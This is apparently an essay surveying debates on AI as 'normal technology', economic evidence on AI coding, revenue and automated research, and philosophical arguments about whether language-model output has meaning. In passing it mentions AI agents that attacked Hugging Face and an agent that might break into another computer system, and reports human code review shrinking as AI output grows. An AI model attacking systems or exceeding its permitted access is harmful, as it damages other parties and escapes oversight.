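The most important point of agreement between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, the effects would not be normal at all. They also thought models might master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, and still fail at booking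 a flight in 2029. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on one version of that benchmark is therefore consistent with both views.

On policy, they agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for rapid improvements in capabilities that a company keeps secret. They also wrote that AI short of strong AGI would mostly serve as a tool and couldn't operate autonomously for long periods, but that is hard to reconcile with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

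The two sides disagree about what happens when AI does AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design can't remove limits that lie outside the system, such as the time a drug trial takes. But in a footnote to their guide, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

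Both sides expected gradual change at this stage, so modest economic effects in 2026 don't settle the argument between them. Even *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

### Models as a new kind of library or market

Another group of scholars thinks the debate about speed misses what kind of technology this is. In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should view a large model as a new way to use information that other people have produced, and not primarily as an intelligent agent. The four are a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist.

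A cultural technology, such as writing, print or a library catalogue, lets people learn from others they will never meet. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, compresses a lot of information into something people can act on. If frost destroys half a coffee harvest, the price rises, and a café owner in another country buys less without knowing about the frost. Millions of people can coordinate through the price even though it leaves out almost everything.

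Farrell and colleagues think large models combine these functions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. The model's summary loses detail, as a price does, but the model can also rearrange what it summarises, which a catalogue can't do. For instance, it can turn a legal argument into a poem.

According to the paper, comparing AI to a library makes its potential effects look larger. Cheap printing, for example, helped bring about the French Revolution. But the paper also gives Wikipedia as an example of a new cultural technology with limited effects, so we can't tell how much AI will matter just from classing it as a cultural technology.

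Models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, so heavy use could make writing and decisions more uniform. Writers and publishers have always argued over how to divide the money from a book, and the owner of a model trained on everyone's work may have much more bargaining power than a publisher has. Relying on a simplified picture can also fail badly. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables that looked stable and paid little attention to the housing market.

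The comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent that can edit files and spend money. Markets and bureaucracies have large effects without having minds, so Farrell and Cosma Shalizi could extend the comparison to agents. But a library catalogue can't break into another computer system, as an agent might. Their *AI as Social Technology* still calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. It adds that AI may be very important, though not in the ways that inherited myths suggest.

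### More code than anyone can check

AI should have shown its economic value first in software, because programmers adopted it early and can test what it produces. Most teams change shared code through pull requests, which are proposals that colleagues can review before accepting.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) follows a company as it tried to meet a mandate to double output. Pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the 2.09 and the 68% cover the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about sixfold, from 11% of the baseline volume to about 67% (2.09 × 32%).

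This is very close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Once writing the code was no longer the obstacle, reviewing it was. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, so the company kept up by having work bypass human reviewers rather than having them review faster. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written by AI took about 22% longer from start to finish. The researchers warn that AI may have written the more complicated changes, which would explain part of the delay.

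Quality doesn't seem to have collapsed, since the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is somewhat reassuring, but a team can undo only the mistakes it notices, and fewer people were looking for them.

A larger study suggests that reviewers elsewhere are stretched too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. By the end of the period, 17% showed signs of AI-written code, and the true share could be higher because AI doesn't always leave a trace. The share of other pull requests that people reviewed stayed near its early 2024 level of about 80%. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code with no sign of AI. Code review is one of the small institutions, like editing for print, that Farrell and colleagues say have to develop around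 a cultural technology, and here it continued with less attention from reviewers.

According to a September 2026 article by MIT Sloan, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A formula that engineers call Amdahl's law shows how such a large gain can shrink. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

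overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If a 180% rise in coding activity means that code is written 2.8 times as fast, then k = 2.8. If writing code had been 36% of the work of producing a release, the team would produce about 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team would produce only 56% more, because it would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. This calculation is only an illustration, since 180% was the top of the range and more activity isn't quite the same as faster work.

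The missing downloads reflect a different kind of limit, since the time people have for apps doesn't grow with the number of apps. Some of the new software may still be valuable to the few people who use it. If a shopkeeper gets an agent to write a stock-keeping program for one shop, that program won't appear in the download figures.

### Profits, adoption and revenue

Surveys of firms show a similar gap between use and results. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The effect may have grown at companies that already reported one, since this measure counts each company once, however large its gain. But the spread of agents hadn't led a new group of companies to notice an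 effect on profit.

Adoption among American businesses in general is growing steadily. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, based on answers to the same Census Bureau survey question. At half a percentage point a month, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. This is only a rough guide, because adoption often speeds up in the middle and slows down later, but the growth looks much more like the spread of earlier technologies than a sudden transformation. The survey also counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it.

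The AI companies' sales are the best evidence on the other side. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, at $6 billion in 2024, over $20 billion in 2025 and over $40 billion by August 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, later reported a figure near $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that signing up for a free chatbot proves little, but customers who pay more every few months presumably think they are getting something useful.

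Companies that buy AI may be wrong about its value. A company can buy it because its competitors have, or because its managers hope for savings that never come. Revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain, so it could also understate the benefits.

Together, $40 billion and $65 billion come to about a third of 1% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, and many of the customers are in other countries. That is small enough to be consistent with a slow start. But if the total doubled every year for five years, it would reach about $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of today's American economy. Either growth like that would soon slow sharply, or Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the pace, and a few more years of sales figures should help show which.

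### How much AI research AI does

Automated AI research matters more to the dispute than any other use of AI, because *AI 2027* predicts that it will break the pattern of gradual change. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company accepted in May 2026. It also says the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

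The first figure measures the amount of text, and a thousand routine lines may matter less than one decision about which experiment to run. The second is meant to measure responsibility, which is closer to what people want to know, but Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The trend would be more convincing if outsiders rated a sample of the same work without knowing the models' ratings.

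OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but calling it "automated" omits how often people had to step in.

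Kirgis and colleagues ran an independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to give a failure rate, and people may be harder on a rival answer to their own question than a neutral judge would be. Still, the agents failed at the work that needs a researcher's judgement, even though they completed the engineering, which tests can check.

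Amdahl's law helps reconcile these findings with METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as before. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the whole process would go twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. Most of the possible acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which may well include choosing good questions and recognising good answers.

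Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* that when AI automates one part of research, the other parts still limit the overall pace, so both sides would expect a modest speed-up now. If AI learned to do those other parts too, the pace could change quickly, with little warning from the earlier figures. Progress would then be limited by computing power and the time that experiments take, and the two sides disagree about how tight those limits would be.

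### Why a small effect so far proves little

An economist who concluded from productivity figures in 1900 that electricity was overrated would have been wrong. People who expect AI to transform the economy often use this example, and it does show that a technology can have a large effect even if that effect takes a long time to appear.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI will have a very large economic effect within 20 years and that it never will. If the chance of seeing only a small effect after four years is 90% on the first view and 98% on the second, seeing one should lower their probability of a large effect only from 50% to about 48%. Almost everyone expected a small effect in the early years, so it is only weak evidence against a large one later.

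The same evidence can count heavily against a forecast with a date. Suppose the claim had been that AI would replace a large share of office workers within those four years, and that there would be only a 5% chance of seeing a small effect if the claim were true. Seeing a small effect should then lower the claim's probability from 50% to about 5%. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in this way, and according to Narayanan's slides, the profession is projected to grow for decades. A person can therefore be right that a company exaggerated what its product would do by 2026 and still have learned almost nothing about what AI will do by 2040.

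Electricity is also a flattering comparison because it eventually succeeded, and people rarely discuss technologies that disappointed for 40 years and never recovered. The economist Paul Krugman accepts that electrification helped economists to predict the delayed benefits of computers, but he gives equal weight to the disappointingly early end of the productivity boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He also points out that radical new technologies didn't drive the great boom after the Second World War. A slow start is therefore not a sign that a large effect is coming, either.

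## Accounts of language on which model output has no meaning

Some linguists and philosophers argue that a language model doesn't understand the text it produces, or even that the text has no meaning until a person reads one into it. If they are right, companies that use words such as "understand" are hyping their models, even if the output is correct and every benchmark score and sales figure is accurate. Their argument rests on theories of what language is rather than on the systems' mistakes, so better scores can't refute it directly.

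Bender and Inie write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that doing a task perfectly wouldn't make a system intelligent, even if people need intelligence to do it. They trace this kind of complaint to 1976, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

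### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a set of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the reply the rules prescribe, and passes it back. The people outside think a fluent speaker wrote it.

Searle argued that the person in the Chinese Room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules, leave the room and become the whole system, and still not know what any character meant. His answer assumes that the person would be aware of any understanding that took place in their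 head. People who define understanding by what a system can do reject that assumption. The Chinese Room gives no reason to expect bad answers from a machine, because Searle supposes from the start that the answers are good.

Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a system could be about anything other than more symbols, which he called the symbol grounding problem. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. An adult who speaks English might eventually decipher the dictionary, but only by matching it to a language and a world they already know.

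Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to the ability to recognise things through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and pick one out at first sight. A learner with some grounded words can therefore learn a great deal from text. Searle was less hopeful because he thought a camera would only give the person in the room more symbols to match.

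### Meaning as a link to intentions

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models in response to academic papers and press articles that described BERT as understanding language. They praised Marcus for cautioning in the *New York Times* that such systems were a long way from truly understanding running prose. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the argument grew out of a 2018 Twitter dispute and that the paper won an award at a leading conference.

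Bender and Koller define linguistic form as anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between forms and what people use them to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which people can use e to convey i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. For example, "It's cold in here" is paired with both the intent to report the temperature and the intent to have somebody close the window.

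An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across all its uses. A listener recovers this meaning from knowledge of the language, then works out the intent from the situation and guesses about the speaker. If a photographer asks a guest to "do a Napoleon", the guest has to realise that this means putting a hand inside their jacket. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) describes a person who wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it's raining. A friend who answers "Yes" has said that it's raining, but can still deny having recommended the umbrella.

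Bender and Koller's argument about language models then has three premises:

1. Meaning connects linguistic forms to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from forms.
3. Forms alone don't contain enough information to recover the connection.

It follows that a language model can't learn meaning, whether defined as the speaker's intent or as conventional meaning. The first premise is a definition, and the second is true of any language model as Bender and Koller define it, a system trained only to predict text. The dispute is therefore mostly about the third premise, which they support with a story about an octopus.

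### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. He then cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

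At first A notices nothing, because most of the messages are small talk and a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with any objects, so he couldn't build one. But he has noticed that B often answered messages of this sort with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A is pleased with the reply only because she assumes that somebody meant it.

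Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. O has no earlier reply to adapt, and Bender and Koller say that he would now fail the test.

To see what a real model would do, they gave the request to GPT-2 as part of a story in which a survival expert is about to give advice. They printed the first five continuations without selecting the best. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to hold the sticks overhead until "your heart will stop", and in a third, to strap them to the chest. When they replaced the expert with the film character Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "just hug it and die".

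Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a number, but none gave eight. They argued that such sums were beyond GPT-2 and any other pure language model.

The octopus story combines a claim about meaning, that O doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, with a prediction about behaviour, that his replies will sooner or later give him away. GPT-2's answers are evidence only for the prediction, and weak evidence about later models, which can add three and five. If O had read millions of pages about bears, sticks and weapons, he might have sent A useful advice, and the claim about meaning could still be true.

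Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that there is a huge amount of text to learn from. They replied that quantity is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and O, the octopus in their thought experiment, would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also handle new cases by following a rule, as a short program does when it adds numbers that nobody has added before. More text might teach O a rule that works for messages about coconuts, even though it wouldn't give him direct contact with one.

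Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation shows how hard it is to test their claim about meaning. Some researchers had trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, without examples of translated sentences. Bender and Koller accepted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who always chose the second interpretation could keep the theory whatever the systems did, but could no longer use it to predict what such systems can't do.

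### Which systems the argument covers

Bender and Koller also imagined training a model on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever showing it a program running, and then asking it to run one. In a second example, they imagined training a model on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point, because the training data leave out what the model would need to pass.

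Most of today's chatbots have also had post-training, with rewards from human raters or automatic checks. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't cover systems that learn from data with information beyond form, such as reading-comprehension tests with marked answers. The strict conclusion therefore applies to a base model, which has only learned to continue text, but not necessarily to a finished assistant.

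An agent may differ even more from Bender and Koller's octopus. They accept that people can communicate about abstract things, such as a computer's file system. An agent that deletes a file and then finds it missing from the folder has had some contact with what the word "file" refers to. That contact is limited to a text listing, but a human programmer using the same command line would see the same listing.

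Bender and Koller cite research on how children learn to answer the common objection that children also learn language by listening to it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German. American infants learned to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word when they and the speaker were attending to the same object, but not when the speaker was behind a screen.

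This is good evidence against the claim that children learn from sound alone, but much weaker evidence about what a machine could learn. The Mandarin study tested sounds, which are part of form, and language models learn form extremely well from text without interacting with people. Television also shows pictures along with the words, so if it isn't enough for a child, the child needs to interact with people as well as see the world.

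### A mathematical version

Bender and Koller conceded that public Java code includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works, for instance by asserting that 2 + 2 equals 4. Programmers mostly write assertions that are true, so a model that read enough of them might work out what the code means. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much meaning a perfect learner could acquire from such assertions.

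They gave their imaginary learner more help than any real model gets. It can ask an "oracle" whether two expressions, e and e′, have the same value in a given context κ, and the oracle is always right:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

The learner has to turn each expression into an internal representation. A separate program with no access to the oracle must then be able to determine, from two representations and a context, whether the expressions are equal in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation and treat it as a form of understanding.

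They proved that emulation is possible if each expression keeps the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings of characters in a fixed order, queries whether each one has the same value as the expression, and stops at the first match. It uses the position of that match as the expression's representation. "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" then get the same number, because both match the same first string. The search may take extremely long, but it always ends, because the strings include the expression itself.

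Here, a learner can work out from assertions alone which expressions have the same value, which limits how far Bender and Koller's third premise generalises. But the learner knows only which expressions are equal, so it could know that "2 + 6" equals "8" without being able to count eight coconuts.

The result changes when an expression can have different values in different contexts, as a variable can in a program. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small languages whose programs check whether some number n is less than M, which differs between languages and can be infinite. The learner doesn't know which language it has, and learns about M only from these comparisons.

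Suppose M is infinite, so every number is less than M, and the learner stops after testing numbers up to 1,000. It would have received the same answers if M were 5,000, so it represents the two languages in the same way, even though 6,000 is less than M only in the first. Stopping later only moves the problem to larger numbers, and a learner that never stops never produces a representation.

The proof is sound, but it requires the learner to be exactly right about every case in every language of the family. Most programmers would be satisfied with a model that was right about nearly all the programs people write. A person who could ask only the same questions would also fail, so the limit comes from the evidence and not from the learner being a machine. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. In their model, the value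 of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" couldn't refer to one dog in this room and another next door.

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) comes closer to ordinary conversation because it concerns what speakers mean in a particular situation and allows a learner to be approximately right. It uses information theory to derive limits on how accurately anyone can recover meaning from a representation of text, and it identifies context outside language as what is missing.

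Such a limit can arise when the text doesn't show whether the writer is sincere. If half the people who write "nice work" are sincere and half are sarcastic, any reader, human or model, will be right only half the time. People do better in person because they can see what the remark is about, such as a broken vase.

### What "stochastic parrot" describes

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, raises concerns about ever larger language models, including their energy use, their cost, the prejudices in their training data and the chance that their output could mislead people. The passage that gave the paper its title, which Singal discusses in *Here’s An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from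 its training data. The model does this using probabilities of how the forms combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

"Stochastic" means involving chance, and the software normally picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. "Haphazardly" is harder to defend, because a system that is much more likely to produce "stove" than "senator" after "she put the kettle on the" isn't picking words haphazardly. "Stitching together sequences" suggests copying, although models can produce sentences that nobody has written before. Of these phrases, only "without any reference to meaning" follows from the octopus argument.

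The paper treated the lack of meaning as a reason for concern, not for calm. People tend to assume that somebody meant a fluent sentence, so they may trust text that nobody takes responsibility for. Bender told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that companies encourage this through design, for example by having chatbots call themselves "I" and show moving dots as if someone were typing.

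Singal reports that the researcher David Manheim grew tired of people repeating "stochastic parrot" without saying what argument they meant by it. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a May 2026 blog post about how people had used the phrase over five years, Bender explained that it was a description, not an empirical hypothesis. According to AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026), she told IEEE Spectrum the following month that she had never meant it to describe all AI, only language models that generate synthetic text.

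If the phrase is only a description, no exam result can refute it. Critics who cite a high score against it and supporters who cite a silly mistake in its favour are both misusing it. But then no one can use it to predict which tasks a model will fail. Its accuracy still depends on whether Bender's account of meaning is right and on how a particular model was built.

In her May post, Bender also conceded that models combining images and text may meet her definition of understanding in a thin way. Her definition requires a link between language and something outside it, and a model trained on captioned photographs can link words to images. The link is thin because matching the word "dog" to a picture of one is only a small part of knowing what a neighbour wants when she says the dog is out again. Many current chatbots accept pictures, so even by Bender's standard it is no longer quite right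 to say that they have no access to meaning.

Some of her other statements claim more than a description would support. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when LLM output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model with consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Luck can't explain how GPT-6 Astra got 91 of the 100 Leipzig questions right, but she may have meant that the system doesn't aim at truth. That is a different claim, because a thermometer doesn't aim at truth either, and it doesn't show the right temperature by luck.

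In one slide presentation, Bender considers which artefacts can recognise communicative intent. She answers "no" for a sign and for a language model used as a chatbot, but "limited" for a calculator, because it can recognise that someone wants the value of a sum. She also answers "limited" for a virtual assistant, within the range of actions it can take. By that reasoning, an LLM agent, which can also take actions, should count as at least "limited". The language model named on her slide is GPT-3, which by itself only produced text.

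### The argument from missing intentions

The octopus's reply, "Cool idea, great job!", still has its conventional English meaning on Bender and Koller's account, even though he doesn't know what it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that an LLM's sentences have any literal meaning. Their argument has two premises:

- A sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has the right kind of intentions.
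- LLMs don't have intentions of that kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will assume she means the cricket bat, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still say her statement was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though it made her harder to understand.

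The meaning of other words also depends on what the speaker intends. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 centimetres if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If a person wrote this, one could ask which she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if an LLM produced it, there would be no correct answer.

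Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that no string of letters has a meaning by itself, even one that forms an unambiguous sentence. The conventions of a language give it a meaning, and the same letters could mean something else in endlessly many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada, so a speaker has to intend one set of conventions.

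This is the most doubtful step in their case for the first premise. Speakers' intentions determine which of two meanings "boot" has, but it doesn't follow that the word would have no meaning without them. A chatbot's reply also appears in an English conversation, on a service that a company offers in English, which seems to rule out the endless list of imaginary languages. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that such clues help readers guess an intention, and that there is no intention behind a chatbot's reply. Externalists disagree, because they think a word's history in a community can fix what it refers to.

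A three-year-old can ask for milk without any theory of linguistic conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions, which a speaker needn't be able to put into words. If Sita's thought about a flying mammal causes her to say "bat", that is enough for her to mean the mammal.

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare how Sita and an LLM answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights, in New York, to New York University. Sita thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train stops near the university, and says so because she wants to help. The LLM only predicts one token after another. They say it never draws on beliefs about New York, because its training gave it information only about tokens. They add that the same kind of network can train on images, brain scans or protein structures, and that nothing in it registers which kind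 of data the numbers represent.

Some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's technical details are weaker than their general point. They argue that a model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or sport, so the model can't tell the meanings apart. But the numbers are the same only at the first step. Later layers change them according to the surrounding words, so "bat" gets different representations in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these are still only patterns among tokens, and that separating two uses of a word isn't the same as intending one of them. That may be right, but the disagreement is then about what counts as an intention, which facts about encoding can't settle alone.

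Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language, English*, whose speakers write exactly the same sentences as English speakers but mean very different things by them. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights as one trained on English. They argue that the model therefore responds to patterns in the words, not to what the words mean.

It is unclear how different the meanings could be. People write that bats sleep upside down because bats do. For speakers of English* to write all the same sentences for equally good reasons, whatever they call "bats" would have to match real bats fact for fact. The thought experiment suggests that text can't settle which of two perfectly matching worlds it describes, but it doesn't show that a model learns nothing about how the things in such a world relate to each other.

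### How people learn from meaningless text

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has meaning, even though a photocopier has no intentions. They explain that the copy keeps the meaning Carson gave the original because the machine hardly changes the text. A copy with enough errors would lose that meaning. They deny that an LLM preserves meaning in a similar way. It has no intentions, and they take the English* example to show that it responds to statistical patterns in its training text, not to whether anyone could understand the words.

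Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Someone who finds the trail will automatically read it as if a competent speaker had written it, but will admit when pressed that the ant said nothing. They call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning". This is close to Bender and Koller's conclusion that A supplied all the meaning in the octopus's messages.

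But the comparison with an ant doesn't explain why LLM output is so often useful. An ant could produce a true sentence about trains only by an enormous coincidence, while a chatbot can do it thousands of times a day. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the usefulness of LLMs unquestionable and accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, by treating the output as if somebody had meant it. For example, if a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, the user should assume that "bat" refers to the animal, because that reading makes the reply relevant and informative.

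They leave open how this kind of knowledge works. A listener can rely on Sita's word when she gives directions, but on their theory a chatbot asserts nothing, so a user can't rely on its word in the same way. The user might instead trust it as people trust an instrument, because it has been right before. Its record of accuracy would then matter more than whether it understands, including to someone who used its instructions to break into a computer.

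## Accounts of language on which model output has meaning

A record of accuracy normally shows how often someone's statements were true. But if a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning, they are neither true nor false, and only the beliefs that readers form from them can be right or wrong. Most people who complain that chatbots spread falsehoods assume that some of the sentences are themselves false. Several philosophers have defended that assumption, usually without claiming that the systems have minds.

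Accounts on which model output has meaning reject different claims in the arguments against it. Bender and Koller argued that meaning connects words to something outside language, and that text alone contains too little information for a model to learn the connection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argued that a sentence has a literal meaning only if its producer has the right intentions, and that LLMs lack them. Rejecting any one of these claims blocks the argument that depends on it, but anyone who holds that model output has meaning must also explain where the meaning comes from.

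### Names and chains of use

Bender and Koller's octopus fails their test partly because he couldn't pick out a coconut if he saw one. This fits an old theory that a name refers to whatever matches the description speakers associate with it. "Barack Obama" would refer to Obama because he is the person who matches most of what people have read and heard about him.

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) rejects this theory with an example based on the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Martha has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. She can now ask whether Obama is still alive, and her question is about him, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

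Kripke explained such cases by the history of the name. Someone first names a thing by pointing to it or describing it. Others hear the name and pass it on, and each refers to the same thing because a chain of uses leads back to it. This is a form of semantic externalism, the view that a speaker's community and surroundings partly determine what her words refer to.

An LLM can't point at anything, so it can't start a chain that way. But when the people who wrote its training data used the name "Obama", they were part of chains that lead back to Obama, and Koch argues that the model can inherit the reference from them. He claims only that the words refer, and leaves aside whether the model intends to refer to anyone. He also assumes that LLMs have no mental states, which makes his claim harder to defend.

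The difficulty is that Kripke required a person who learns a name to intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark has left the chain. Koch thinks this intention matters only when the person learns the name. After that, she keeps referring to the same thing unless she intends to change what the name refers to.

Koch argues that an LLM's design serves the same purpose as that first intention. Kripke included the requirement to exclude cases where someone takes up a name and uses it for something else. People are free to do that, so their intentions matter. Developers build a model to continue the uses in its training data, which keeps the reference the same without any intention on the model's part.

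Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had already drawn a similar conclusion from Kripke's theory, though Koch notes that they left open whether reference requires particular intentions. Their main point is that a model's training data consist of words people have used to talk about things, and that this history is part of what makes the words refer. A mark an ant leaves in the sand may have the same shape as "Obama" but has no such history.

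If externalists are right, a model can refer to coconuts without having to work out from text what "coconut" refers to, just as Martha can refer to Obama without having to identify him in a crowd. Externalists can therefore accept that text contains too little information to work out what a word refers to and still say that the model's words refer.

Baggio and Murphy favour an internalist account, on which meaning depends mainly on what is in a speaker's mind. They accept the argument for names but warn against generalising it to other words. Many words can't be traced back through a chain of uses to one thing. In "the book weighs a kilo and has sold a million copies", "book" refers to both a physical object and a work that exists in many copies. A chain of uses doesn't explain how a reader moves between the two.

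Externalism also sets a low standard for meaning. GPT-2's advice to hug a bear would count as meaningful but terrible advice about bears. Since externalism gives meaning to the output of such a weak model, it can't support a company's claim that its latest model is intelligent.

### A dispute about parrots and Swahili

The philosopher Mitchell Green agrees that LLM output has meaning but thinks Koch made the case harder than it needed to be. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Green, like Bender and Koller, distinguishes what a speaker is trying to get across from what the words conventionally mean. "Crepuscular" means active at dawn and dusk even if most English speakers don't know that. Green argues that the stochastic parrots paper confuses the two when it concludes that LLM output has no meaning because there is no communicative intent behind it.

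He uses an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who called uttering words as part of a language, in line with its grammar, a phatic act. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means and still produce a sentence that means the dog barks, as long as he was sensitive to its grammar, for instance to the fact that its first word is a noun and its second a verb. If dust settled on a table in the same shapes, it would not form words, because grammar would have played no part in producing the shapes.

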